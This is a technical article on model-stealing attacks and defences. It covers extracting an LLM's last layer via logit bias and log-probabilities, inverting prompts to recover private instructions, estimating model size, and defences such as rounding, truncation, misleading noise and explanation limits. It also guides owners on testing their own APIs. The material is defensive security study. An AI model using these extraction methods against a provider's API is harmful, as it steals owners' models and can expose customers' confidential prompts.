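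The last layer could still help an attacker learn other things. A model's width often correlates with its total size, which many companies keep secret. An attacker who knows the layer can also work backwards from the model's answers to its hidden vectors. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that the log-probabilities of about $h$ tokens are enough to recover the hidden vector up to an unknown linear transformation. In the example with five tokens, the scores of tokens 1 and 2 suffice. Inversion methods use this information to reconstruct a prompt the attacker can't see, such as the private instructions a company places before each customer's message.

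*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on a model's scores could predict properties of its input that the question hadn't asked about. The classifiers did better than chance with as few as 100 examples, even when they saw only the top 20 scores. This leaks input data rather than parameters, but it matters to an owner whose prompts contain confidential material.

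### Why token bias and log-probabilities were worse together

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned scores for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, which on their own are of little use for extracting the last layer. Each new prompt produces a new hidden vector with $h$ unknown numbers. If $h$ is 4,096 and the API returns five scores per prompt, each prompt adds five equations and 4,096 unknowns, so using more prompts increases the shortage of equations. The attacker needs at least $h$ scores for the same prompt.

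Token bias, which OpenAI calls logit bias, made this possible. It lets a customer add a number to a token's score before the model chooses the next token. Developers use it to ban words, keep output to a fixed format or shift a model's style.

If the API returns only text, an attacker who changes the logit bias can see when one token overtakes another. Each answer is only a label, so measuring the gap between two scores takes a series of comparisons, as does finding the boundary of a linear classifier. An API that returns log-probabilities but accepts no bias gives precise numbers, but only for the most likely tokens.

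With both features, the customer chooses which tokens reach the list and then reads their values. The customer knows the bias they set, so they can remove its effect. Using the same prompt keeps the rest of the calculation unchanged. The two features therefore gave an attacker precise numbers for quantities of their choice, as confidence values and freely chosen inputs had done for Tramèr and colleagues.

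Carlini and colleagues measured how well they could recover individual scores under different restrictions.

| What the API returned, with token bias allowed | Queries per score | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of the top five tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Log-probability of the top token only, with a choice of just two bias values | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Text only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |
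| Text only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |

The attack in the second row works because probabilities add up to 1. Making one token less likely makes every other token slightly more likely, and the size of the increase depends on how likely the suppressed token was originally, so an owner can't prevent the attack just by shortening the API's list of token probabilities to one token.

Removing log-probabilities does not stop the leak either. The best text-only method took about 15 times as many queries as the best method with log-probabilities, and Carlini and colleagues put the overall difference in cost at about tenfold. They also show that their text-only method needs at most twice as many queries as the minimum for any text-only method.

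Finlayson and colleagues estimated that obtaining the image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost \$512 with log-probabilities and \$16,384 without them. The second figure is based on an older text-only method that needs 800,000 calls for each full list of scores. At the same price per call, using the 3.7 queries per token in the table would cost about \$7,600.

Once someone has the image, they can work out each later list by measuring fewer scores. In the example, token 3's score is always the sum of the scores of tokens 1 and 2, so an attacker who has learned that rule doesn't need to measure token 3. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 4,096 scores determine the other 96,000 or so. Anyone with the image could publish it for reuse, and it would stay valid until the provider changed the last layer.

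### How providers responded

Until 2023, OpenAI let customers request log-probabilities at every position of their own prompt, which would have given an attacker many lists of scores from a single query. OpenAI then limited log-probabilities to tokens that the model generated.

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but the paper doesn't describe the changes in detail. Finlayson and colleagues believed OpenAI was relying on the high cost of recovering scores without log-probabilities. They thought this defense was inadequate because knowing the model's image greatly reduces that cost.

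Both teams considered removing token bias. Finlayson and colleagues expected this to work, since nobody knew how to recover full lists of scores without token bias, but customers would lose a useful feature. As a milder measure, a provider can refuse requests that ask for both token bias and log-probabilities, which leaves an attacker with the slower text-only method.

Carlini and colleagues also suggested replacing token bias with a block-list, so that customers could ban tokens but not otherwise adjust their likelihood. They expected this to prevent the attack, which seems too optimistic if the service still returns log-probabilities calculated after the ban. Banning a token spreads its probability over the remaining tokens, so their increase reveals how likely the banned token was, just as the change caused by a small bias does.

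A service could instead report the probabilities calculated before it applies any bias. This stops customers from moving tokens into the list of alternatives, but they could still force the model to produce any token and read its probability, so the service must also withhold the probabilities of forced tokens.

Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt is hard. The service would have to track queries across all its users, because an attacker could open several accounts. The limit also can't depend on the model's true width, because an attacker who found the limit would then learn the width.

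The owner can also add extra columns to the model's last matrix and fill the matching places in the hidden vector with random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small's hidden vector appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Building a model without the low-rank last layer would remove the weakness completely, but that means training a new model. Adding enough noise to the scores also works, but it makes them less useful to customers who rely on them.

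### What OpenAI and Google return now

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, still documents both features. Customers can request the log-probability of each output token and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, four times as many as Carlini and colleagues used in 2024. Customers can also set a bias between −100 and 100 for chosen tokens. OpenAI states that it adds the bias before choosing the token, but does not say whether the returned log-probabilities include it.

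Whether an API returns log-probabilities depends on the model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users quote an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. With reasoning switched off, their tests returned log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternative tokens caused server errors on three of these models. The errors look like faults rather than policy, because GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives.

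According to OpenAI's model guide, customers can switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI withholds token probabilities from these models whenever reasoning is on, as it does for GPT-5, then GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never return them.

Google has changed access to log-probabilities more than once. Users earlier reported a daily limit on requests for log-probabilities and found that several Gemini models refused such requests, according to the developer forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*. In July 2025, Google announced access to log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Dong (2025) explains in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that customers could see the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. The number of alternatives ranges from 1 to 20, according to the documentation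 of LangChain, a software library that connects to Google's models.

Google's newer Gemini models no longer return token log probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but then produced an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a forum user, J_Kvt, reported that the feature still worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the two newer models. A reply, apparently from Google staff, confirmed that the change was intentional and applied to all 3.X models. It gave no reason, so the change may have had nothing to do with extraction.

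### Estimating the width without token bias

Since 2024, researchers have tried to learn about the last layer from more restricted interfaces. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume that the API returns only the log-probability of each token it generates and accepts no logit bias. They write that most commercial providers now restrict their APIs this way, although OpenAI's documentation describes a less restricted one.

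NightVision uses random sampling instead of logit bias to collect log-probabilities. Its prompts are unusual sequences of characters, after which almost any token might come next. Each sample reveals one token's log-probability. After enough samples of enough prompts, the attacker has a table of log-probabilities for the same set of tokens under thousands of prompts, and can examine its rank.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with between 135 million and 30 billion parameters. The estimated width was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve, but the worst errors were between 49% and 64%, probably because the sampling had not yielded enough shared tokens to reach the true rank. The average error was only 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters.

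The method used between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model. The median was about 400 billion, which would cost about \$400,000 at one dollar per million tokens. To get within 30% of the true width, the method needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as an attack with token bias.

NightVision may not work at all on OpenAI's interface. A user in another forum thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claims that OpenAI masks the probability of any token sampled from below the top 20. If so, an attacker would get at most 20 useful values for each prompt, but NightVision needs thousands.

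Ellis and colleagues also estimate a model's depth, meaning its number of layers, from how long it takes to respond. For a long prompt of $\ell$ tokens, the time before the first output token grows roughly in proportion to

$$L\,\ell^2\,h,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. They measured this relation on models of known size and then solved it for $L$. The depth and width together give a rough parameter count.

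When the attacker knew the true width, the average error for models with at least 3 billion parameters was about 50% for both depth and parameter count. In the full attack on larger models, which also had to estimate width, the average errors were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The researchers ran the target models themselves, and a commercial service with changing traffic and unknown hardware would be harder to time. Their parameter-count estimates also used each model's real internal proportions where a registry listed them, which an attacker wouldn't have for a secret model. NightVision can roughly estimate a model's size through an API, but it doesn't recover any of the model's parameters.

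### How much text alone reveals

An attacker who sees only text can estimate token probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token appears. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this method to test whether someone built a model from another developer's. With up to 16 samples per prompt, the counts gave strong statistical evidence about OLMo-7B, an open model. But the test needs only a rough ranking of the probabilities, and it combines evidence from a very large number of prompts.

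Extracting the last layer requires much greater precision. Estimating a probability $p$ to within a relative error $r$ takes about $1/(pr^2)$ samples. For a token that appears once in a million samples, estimating its probability to within 1% takes about 10 billion samples, and the attacker would need similar precision for thousands of tokens under thousands of prompts. Sampling text therefore can't realistically replace log-probabilities here unless the service also offers token bias.

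Returning only the most likely tokens does much less to hide a model's behaviour on a particular prompt than to protect its last layer. Suppose an API lists 20 tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.98. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access (2026)* shows that the largest total variation distance between two distributions that fit such a list equals the missing probability, here 0.02. The missing tokens would therefore matter little to someone training an imitation, but their scores are nearly all of what someone would need to extract the last layer.

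A model's text output can also give a rough idea of its size. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li that tests a model on obscure factual questions. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them to answer correctly, and storing more facts takes more parameters. Comparing its accuracy with that of open models of known size gives an estimate of its parameter count. Restricting token probabilities or token bias doesn't affect this estimate.

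## Rounding, truncating or perturbing confidence values

As a compromise between returning full confidence values and returning only labels, a model's owner can round the values, return only some of them, or add errors to them. How well this protects the model depends on the attack. Small errors have little effect on an attacker solving for the weights of a linear model, but they can stop one from mapping a decision tree. An attacker can also ignore the values and use a label-only attack, so a service that still returns the right labels protects its model no better than one that returns only labels.

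### Rounding

Rounding adds a small error to each equation. The table shows how this affects the attacker's copy of the logistic regression with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5, when the attacker sends the same three queries as before and solves the equations in the usual way. The last column shows how often the copy and the original agree on labels for inputs drawn uniformly with both features between −1 and 1.

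| Decimals returned | Answers | Recovered weights | Recovered offset | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | 2.00, −1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Two | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 1.95, −0.98 | 0.49 | 99.96% |
| One | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.79, −0.81 | 0.41 | 98.5% |

When the API returns confidence values to one decimal place, the copied model's weights are off by 10% and 19%, but it still gives the right label 98.5% of the time. This is because the errors shrink all the parameters, and the decision boundary depends only on the ratios between the parameters.

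Rounding a confidence $p$ hides more about the raw score, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The slope of this function is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at a confidence of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. If the service returns two decimals, an answer of 0.50 means that the raw score is between −0.02 and 0.02, but an answer of 0.99 means that it is between 4.18 and 5.29. An answer of 1.00 means only that the score is above 5.29, and an attacker who puts 1.00 into the formula gets infinity. Rounding therefore hides more when the model is nearly certain about most real records, but an attacker who can send any input will look for ones with a confidence near one half.

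An attacker can also reduce the error in the recovered weights by querying more inputs. Rounding errors differ between inputs and largely cancel out when the attacker fits one model to all the answers. If the errors are unrelated, a hundred times as many queries cut the typical error in the weights about tenfold. Repeating the same query doesn't help, because the service rounds the answer the same way each time.

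A line search can remove the rounding error almost completely. Suppose the service rounds confidence values to one decimal and the attacker moves along the first feature from the origin. The returned value changes from 0.6 to 0.7 at 0.0595 and from 0.7 to 0.8 at 0.2993. The unrounded values at those points must be 0.65 and 0.75, so the raw scores are 0.619 and 1.099. The score rises by 0.480 over a distance of 0.240, so the first weight is 2. This takes about as many queries as searching for the boundary from labels, but it also gives the scale of the weights, which labels don't reveal.

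Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on their softmax models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on equation-solving, and BigML already returned only five. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies retrained on labels alone.

Rounding protected classification trees more, because it makes more leaves indistinguishable by their confidence values. At three decimals, for example, 0.83127 and 0.83134 become identical. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the top-down attack on four of the six classification trees, even though the attack used partial inputs. The IRS Tax Patterns and Email Importance trees were no better protected until the service rounded to two decimals.

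The number of duplicate names before rounding was a poor predictor of which trees would benefit. The four trees that rounding protected included German Credit, which had almost no duplicates, but not Email Importance, which had many. Rounding the confidence values did not protect the two regression trees, because each leaf's prediction was unique. The owner could round the predictions too, but customers are more likely to notice that.

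Most customers lose little when a service returns 0.83 instead of 0.83127. The exception is a model that predicts rare events. If a fraud detector gives typical transactions probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.004, rounding to two decimals turns them all into 0.00, and the customer can no longer rank them.

### Returning only the most likely classes

Truncation omits the probabilities of some classes and leaves the rest exact. For a softmax model, any two listed classes still give one exact linear equation in the difference between their parameters. The ten-class digits model has $9 \times 65 = 585$ such differences to find. If the service lists two classes per answer, the attacker needs at least 585 queries for this method instead of 65, and must find enough inputs that put each class in the top two. By comparison, the label-only retraining attack used 65,000 queries on the same model.

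For surrogates, the effect depends on how much the copy would have learned from the hidden probabilities. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested the extreme case, in which the service returns only the top label, by training copies of image classifiers on 50,000 answers. Losing the probabilities reduced the copy's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and by 23.4 points on a set of 200 bird species. Probabilities presumably matter more for the birds because they show which species look alike. Hiding only the lower-ranked probabilities has less effect, as the experiment with 1,000 ImageNet classes showed.

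Any confidence information the owner removes is also lost to honest customers. In *How to Steer Your Adversary*, Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022) noted that language-model services from OpenAI and AI21 were then returning only the top 2% and 0.03% of their probabilities. They objected that this harms customers who could use the missing values and makes the model harder for outsiders to examine.

### Random noise

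Adding fresh random noise to every answer is weak protection, because an attacker can repeat the same query and average the answers. Averaging 100 answers reduces noise with a typical size of 0.05 to about 0.005. The owner can prevent this by computing the noise from the input, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But an attacker who fits one model to the answers for many different inputs still averages over the errors in those answers.

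Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used several kinds of random noise as baselines in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*. Two of them changed 11% and 12% of the labels that a digit classifier returned. Copies trained on those answers still agreed with the unperturbed classifier 93% of the time, the same as with no noise. The copies therefore differed from the classifier on 7% of labels, a smaller share than the noise changed for customers.

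Adding noise that keeps the classes in their original order does not change the predicted label, but Lee and colleagues found its effect on model stealing unpredictable. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the copy's agreement with the original model from 82% to 46%, while on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST it made no difference.

### Noise designed to mislead a copy

If random errors cancel out during training, the owner can try to choose errors that don't. Lee and colleagues proposed a fixed distortion called the reverse sigmoid. It replaces each probability $y$ with

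$$y - \beta\left(\sigma\big(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(y)\big) - \tfrac12\right)$$

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $\sigma^{-1}(y)$ is $\ln(y/(1-y))$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the distortion and $\gamma$ its shape. The formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, and it often sends two different probabilities to the same value. With $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, both 0.001 and 0.18 become about 0.24 before rescaling, so an attacker who sees the result can't tell which it was.

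The main test used an attacker who trusted the probabilities. With 19,200 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with the original from 82% to 40%. Lee and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Agreement was 10% when the attacker built the same distortion into the copy, 18% with a different training loss, and 22% with a small network trained to undo the distortion. It was 78% when the attacker discarded the probabilities and kept only the top label.

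Without the defence, the attacker would have reached the same 78% with 4,800 queries, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries needed. The paper's headline figure of a 64-fold increase comes from handwritten digits, where 300 images with probabilities gave 97% agreement and 19,200 images with only labels gave 96%. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) also criticises the method for failing against label-only attacks, and instead tries to build resistance into the network's parameters.

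The defense distorted customers' confidence values more than the average error per class suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that this error stayed below 0.2 on most data sets. For the digits it was 0.17, but over ten classes that makes a total variation distance of 0.85, close to the maximum of 1. The defense also changed some labels. On CIFAR-10 the defended service agreed with its undisturbed model only 85% of the time, though its accuracy fell by just two points.

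Orekondy and colleagues tried to disrupt the surrogate's training. A surrogate learns in small steps, and each answer from the service determines the direction in which training moves its parameters. Their method, MAD ("maximising angular deviation"), looks for the false answer that turns this step furthest from its true direction. The owner can't see the attacker's copy, so the method uses a network with random weights instead. For each class, it calculates the step that would result if the service put all the probability on that class. It then picks the most misleading class and moves the true answer part of the way towards it. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third class is the most misleading, the service might return 0.54, 0.16 and 0.30.

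MAD was tested on six image classifiers against four attacks of 50,000 queries each. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of the copy made by the strongest attack fell from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service's own accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the service's by two points. MAD distorted the probabilities more than the labels. Reducing the digit copy's accuracy below 80% required a total variation distance of about 0.48, compared with about 0.75 for the reverse sigmoid and random noise.

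Orekondy and colleagues also let the attacker try other architectures and training methods, and repeat queries. The attacker did best by keeping only the top label. Against the version of MAD that never changes a label, this restored up to all of the performance the copy would have had without the defense. Against the version that may change labels, the CIFAR-10 copy was still nine percentage points less accurate than without the defense. MAD therefore still works against a label-only attacker by returning wrong labels, which honest customers also receive.

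*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) proposes giving false answers mainly to unusual queries, to try to keep answers accurate for honest customers. A detector identifies inputs that look unlike the training data, and the service mixes the output of a second network, trained to be wrong, into its answers. The defence depends on attackers lacking realistic inputs and on customers not sending unusual ones. In tests reported in *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), the defence at its strictest setting reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.56% to 85.14%.

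Mazeika and colleagues made targeted noise faster to compute and more effective. The computation MAD needs grows with the number of classes, whereas theirs takes roughly as much as three extra predictions. They choose a direction in which to push the copy's parameters, work out how far each class's probability would push them that way, and move probability from the least useful classes to the most useful one. They prove this is the best possible change of a given size. Their full defence, GRAD², uses the same direction for every query, so that the pushes add up across the attacker's training data.

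The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10, for an attacker who sent 183,763 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. Each figure is the copy's error rate, which was 9.0% without any defence. In the first two columns, the service accepts up to one or five percentage points of extra error, and in the other two it limits the average change to the probabilities.

| Defence | Service error +1 | Service error +5 | Total variation 0.05 | Total variation 0.25 |
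|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in a random wrong label | 9.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive misinformation | 10.4% | 16.3% | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| MAD | 12.6% | 22.6% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| GRAD² | 16.4% | 23.4% | 9.5% | 15.5% |

If the returned probabilities must stay close to the true ones, none of the defences makes the copy much worse. At a total variation distance of 0.05, the best of them adds half a percentage point to the copy's error. If the defender accepts one extra mistake per hundred answers, GRAD² nearly doubles the copy's error, but the copy is still right 83.6% of the time.

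The experiment also favoured the owner because the stand-in network had trained on the attacker's queries, which a real owner would first have to pick out from other users' queries. When Mazeika and colleagues let the attacker keep only the top labels, the copies were usually worse than those trained on the altered probabilities, but they degraded less as the owner increased the noise.

### An attacker who tries to recover the true values

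In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume an attacker who knows the defence and can run it on any probabilities. The attacker first estimates the true probabilities from the returned ones, then trains the copy on the estimates. They write that recent attacks of this kind had significantly weakened earlier defences.

The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the true answers that could have produced the returned one, weighted by how likely each is. In principle, the attacker can find it by running the defence on a huge number of possible answers and looking up those that produce the returned one. If the reverse sigmoid could have turned either 0.001 or 0.18 into the returned value, and the attacker considers them equally likely, the estimate is about 0.09. A lookup table for all the queries at once would be impossibly large, so in practice Tang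 and colleagues' attacker works on one answer at a time and considers only possible answers close to the true one.

ModelGuard has two versions. ModelGuard-W is based on the assumption that the attacker won't recover much, and it returns the most harmful answer within a limit on the change. ModelGuard-S is designed to leave a large error in even the best possible estimate of the true answers. Tang and colleagues prove that this error has a lower limit that rises with the attacker's remaining uncertainty about those answers, so the defence is designed to increase that uncertainty. Rounding also increases it slightly, since every confidence value from 0.615 to 0.625 becomes 0.62. Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard protects considerably better than earlier defences against attackers who adapt, with less damage to the probabilities.

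Both versions leave the top label unchanged, so they can't protect a model better than returning only labels would. This matters most for simple models. Lee, Orekondy, Mazeika and their colleagues all tested neural networks, where a copy learns less from labels than from probabilities. In a linear classifier, noise that preserves labels can hide only the scale of the weights. Recovering answers one at a time also ignores the fact that the same few parameters must fit all of them, which is an especially strong clue for simple models.

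*Model-Guardian* (2025) defends against attackers who have no real data and send images from a generator. It returns false predictions that flatten the peaks in the probabilities while preserving the relations between classes. This reduced the copies' accuracy by 19% to 35% across six attacks. A separate component tries to recognise generated images, so it isn't designed for attackers who send ordinary photographs. *Model Privacy* (2025) takes a theoretical approach, comparing how much defences reduce a model's usefulness with the protection they guarantee against an attacker whose method the owner doesn't know. It covers polynomial regression, nearest-neighbour models and kernel ridge regression as well as neural networks.

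### Why differential privacy does not hide parameters

Differential privacy adds randomness for a different purpose, to limit what a trained model reveals about any one person in the training data. A training algorithm $T$ is differentially private with parameter $\epsilon$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[T(D') \in S].$$

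When $\epsilon$ is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes which models training is likely to produce. The guarantee applies to the finished parameters, so it holds even if the owner publishes them.

Tramèr and colleagues give the extreme example of a logistic regression algorithm that ignores the training data and sets every weight and the offset to zero. It is perfectly private because the parameters it produces never depend on anyone's record. But the model returns a confidence value of 0.5 for every input, and equation-solving still recovers all the parameters. In a more useful model, private training might change a weight from 2 to 2.1, and the attacker would recover 2.1.

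Private training is still worth considering if the owner mainly wants to protect the training data, because its privacy guarantee holds even if someone extracts the model. It did badly as a defence against copying in Orekondy and colleagues' experiments. To keep the copy's accuracy below 70%, they had to add so much noise during training that the service's own accuracy fell severely, whereas MAD kept the copy below 70% while lowering the service's accuracy by about one percentage point.

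An owner could instead apply differential privacy to the parameters, so that an answer reveals little about which of two similar models produced it. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues left open how this would work and how much noise it would need. *FDINet* (2023) cites a later proposal for a layer that applies differential privacy at the decision boundary. The added randomness gives some customers with borderline cases the wrong label. The guarantee also weakens as answers accumulate, and an attacker can collect thousands of them.

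### Explanations that give the numbers back

A service that withholds confidence values can still reveal the model's parameters by explaining its decisions. The most direct case is a gradient explanation, which shows how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly. For a linear model, the gradient of the raw score is the list of weights. If the service in the example returned "yes" with a gradient explanation of (2, −1), a single query would reveal both weights. A line search on the labels would then give the offset.

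Taking the gradient of the probability instead hides very little. This gradient equals $p(1-p)\,w$, which is (0.470, −0.235) at the origin of the example, so the attacker can still see the ratio of the weights. At the boundary, where $p$ is one half, it is exactly a quarter of the weights, so the attacker also learns their scale, which a label-only service would have hidden.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied this leak in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), which Orekondy and colleagues class among the attacks that recover exact parameters. The leak affects ReLU networks as well as linear models, because the gradient changes by a multiple of a hidden unit's weights when that unit switches on or off. For the earlier unit with weights 2 and −1 and a multiplier of 3, the gradient changes by (6, −3) when the unit switches on and by (−6, 3) when it switches off.

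In a network with one hidden layer, one explanation on each side of the bend therefore gives all of a unit's weights up to scale and sign. Each explanation contains one number per feature, so the number of queries need not grow with the number of features. An attacker who used labels would need thousands of line searches to get the same information on a CIFAR-10 network.

Gradients also help attackers train surrogate models. An attacker without real data may train a generator to produce useful queries, which requires knowing how the service's output responds to changes in the input. Without explanations, estimating this takes many extra queries. *FDINet* cites MEGEX, an attack that uses gradient explanations for data-free extraction, and Oliynyk and colleagues cite two other attacks based on explanations.

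Feature attributions divide a prediction among the features, for example by reporting that income raised a loan applicant's score by 1.2 and debts lowered it by 0.8. In a linear model, a common method assigns feature $i$ the amount

$$w_i\,(x_i - m_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the feature's average value. An attacker who changes $x_i$ by 1 and watches its attribution change by 2 knows that $w_i$ is 2, without having to know the average. By changing all the features at once, the attacker can find every weight from two queries. If the service also reports the average raw score, adding the attributions to it gives the raw score of the input, and equation-solving works as if the owner had never removed the confidence values.

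Attributions from a non-linear model are harder to convert into weights, but they can still help train a copy. An explanation that lists only the two or three most important features, without amounts, reveals much less per query.

A counterfactual explanation directly reveals a point on the boundary. For the origin in the example, the nearest boundary point is (−0.2, 0.1). The step from the origin to that point is perpendicular to the boundary, so the weights are in the ratio 2 : −1. The raw score at that point is zero, so the offset must be half the size of the second weight. From this one answer, the attacker learns everything that labels can reveal, which took 23 queries with line searches.

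The result depends on how the service measures distance. If it minimises the total change across the features, it would return (−0.25, 0), changing only the first feature. The attacker then gets one point on the boundary without a line search, but no direction. If the service rounds its suggestions or prefers realistic ones, the point may lie some way past the boundary, which makes the equation approximate.

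For more complex models, each counterfactual is an extra training example near the decision boundary, where a copy makes most of its mistakes. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* includes DualCF, an attack built on counterfactuals, and the exact attack on random forests also relies on them. The owner may be unable to leave counterfactuals out, because a rejected applicant has good reason to ask what would have changed the decision. Giving them only for real applications, not for inputs a client invents, would at least stop an attacker from choosing which inputs get a counterfactual.

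## How an owner can test whether a restricted interface is enough

Published query counts are only a rough guide to how exposed a service is, because researchers measured them on other models. An owner can get a better estimate by attacking a private copy of the model through the same interface that customers use, then comparing the cost of a successful attack with the value of the stolen model.

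### Deciding what has to stay secret

The owner first has to decide what to protect, because that determines what counts as a successful attack.

| What must stay secret | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Error in the recovered weights, ignoring differences that never change an answer |
| Behaviour | Agreement on realistic inputs, compared with a model built without any queries |
| A detector's boundary | How often inputs altered to fool the copy also fool the original |
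| Training records | How many members of the training set an attacker can identify with few false accusations |

The owner should next list everything the service returns. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its July 2026 edition lists outputs to consider restricting, including confidence scores, raw scores, class rankings, labels, embeddings (a model's internal numerical summaries of its inputs) and model metadata. The owner should add explanations, error messages, batch results and the examples in the documentation, because a single printed confidence value can reveal the scale of a linear model.

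The owner should also list what the service accepts as input, including whether clients can leave fields blank, send values outside the normal range or use many decimal places, and whether any setting, such as token bias, lets them shift the answer.

The owner should then assume that the attacker knows the model class, because an attacker can test several classes on the same set of answers. Hiding the training settings gives no better protection. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied classifiers of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They chose the copy's learning rate and training time by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the collected answers and checking on the remaining fifth, with a different fifth held out each time. These copies performed at least as well as copies trained with the original's settings.

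### Running the attacks on a private copy

The test copy should use the same input checks, feature processing and rounding as the live service, and return nothing the service would withhold. Before testing BigML's trees on their own computers, Tramèr and colleagues queried the live service to see which fields its responses contained. An owner needs two versions of this interface, one that returns confidence values and one that returns only labels.

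The right attacks depend on the model class. For a logistic regression, the tester can solve equations when confidence values are available, and use line searches and adaptive retraining when they aren't. For a decision tree, the tester can use path-finding when confidence values are available. When the API returns only labels, active learning is the best available test. For a neural network, the tester should train one copy with the original's architecture and another that starts from a good pre-trained model, if one exists for the task.

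MITRE recommends written rules for such exercises, covering the authorised systems and accounts, the data, the resource limits and the conditions for stopping. It also advises setting the success criteria in advance. Otherwise, an owner who sees 97% agreement after the test may decide that only 99% would have been a problem.

The tester should run each attack with a range of query budgets. Tramèr and colleagues tried between half a query and 100 queries per parameter in their label-only tests. The tester should then plot agreement against the number of queries, with one curve for each interface and separate plots for real test records and uniformly random inputs. The horizontal gap between the two curves shows how many more queries an attacker needs when confidence values are hidden. If the label-only copy reaches 95% agreement after 20,000 queries and the copy made with confidence values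 reaches it after 500, the restriction has made that level of copying take 40 times as many queries. If the label-only curve is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has not found the limit of what an attacker could achieve.

If the two models agree on all of $n$ independent test inputs, they may still disagree on others, but the owner can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about $3/n$ of inputs from the same source. For 10,000 test inputs, that is 0.03%.

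### What the queries cost

In 2016, Amazon charged \$0.0001 per prediction and took about 0.1 seconds to answer each query. The table applies these figures to the average query counts in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments. The last column shows how long the attack would take if the service allowed 1,000 queries a day.

| Original model | Answers returned | Queries | Fees | Time, one query after another | Days under the quota |
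|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Confidence values | 41 | \$0.004 | 4 seconds | Under 1 |
| | Labels | 827 | \$0.08 | 83 seconds | Under 1 |
| Softmax regression | Confidence values | 260 | \$0.03 | 26 seconds | Under 1 |
| | Labels | 26,000 | \$2.60 | 43 minutes | 26 |
| Network with 20 hidden units | Confidence values | 5,410 | \$0.54 | 9 minutes | 5.4 |
| | Labels | 108,200 | \$10.82 | 3 hours | 108 |

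Hiding the softmax model's confidence values makes the attack a hundred times as expensive, but the attack still costs less than three dollars. At a higher price of one cent per prediction, the label-only attack would cost \$260 for the softmax model and \$1,082 for the network. An owner should redo the calculation with the service's current price, including any volume discount or free allowance.

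Query fees are only part of what an attacker spends. If a copy is worth $V$ to the attacker, the price per query is $p$, and the attack takes $q$ queries plus $F$ dollars of labour and computing, the attack pays when

$$V > qp + F.$$

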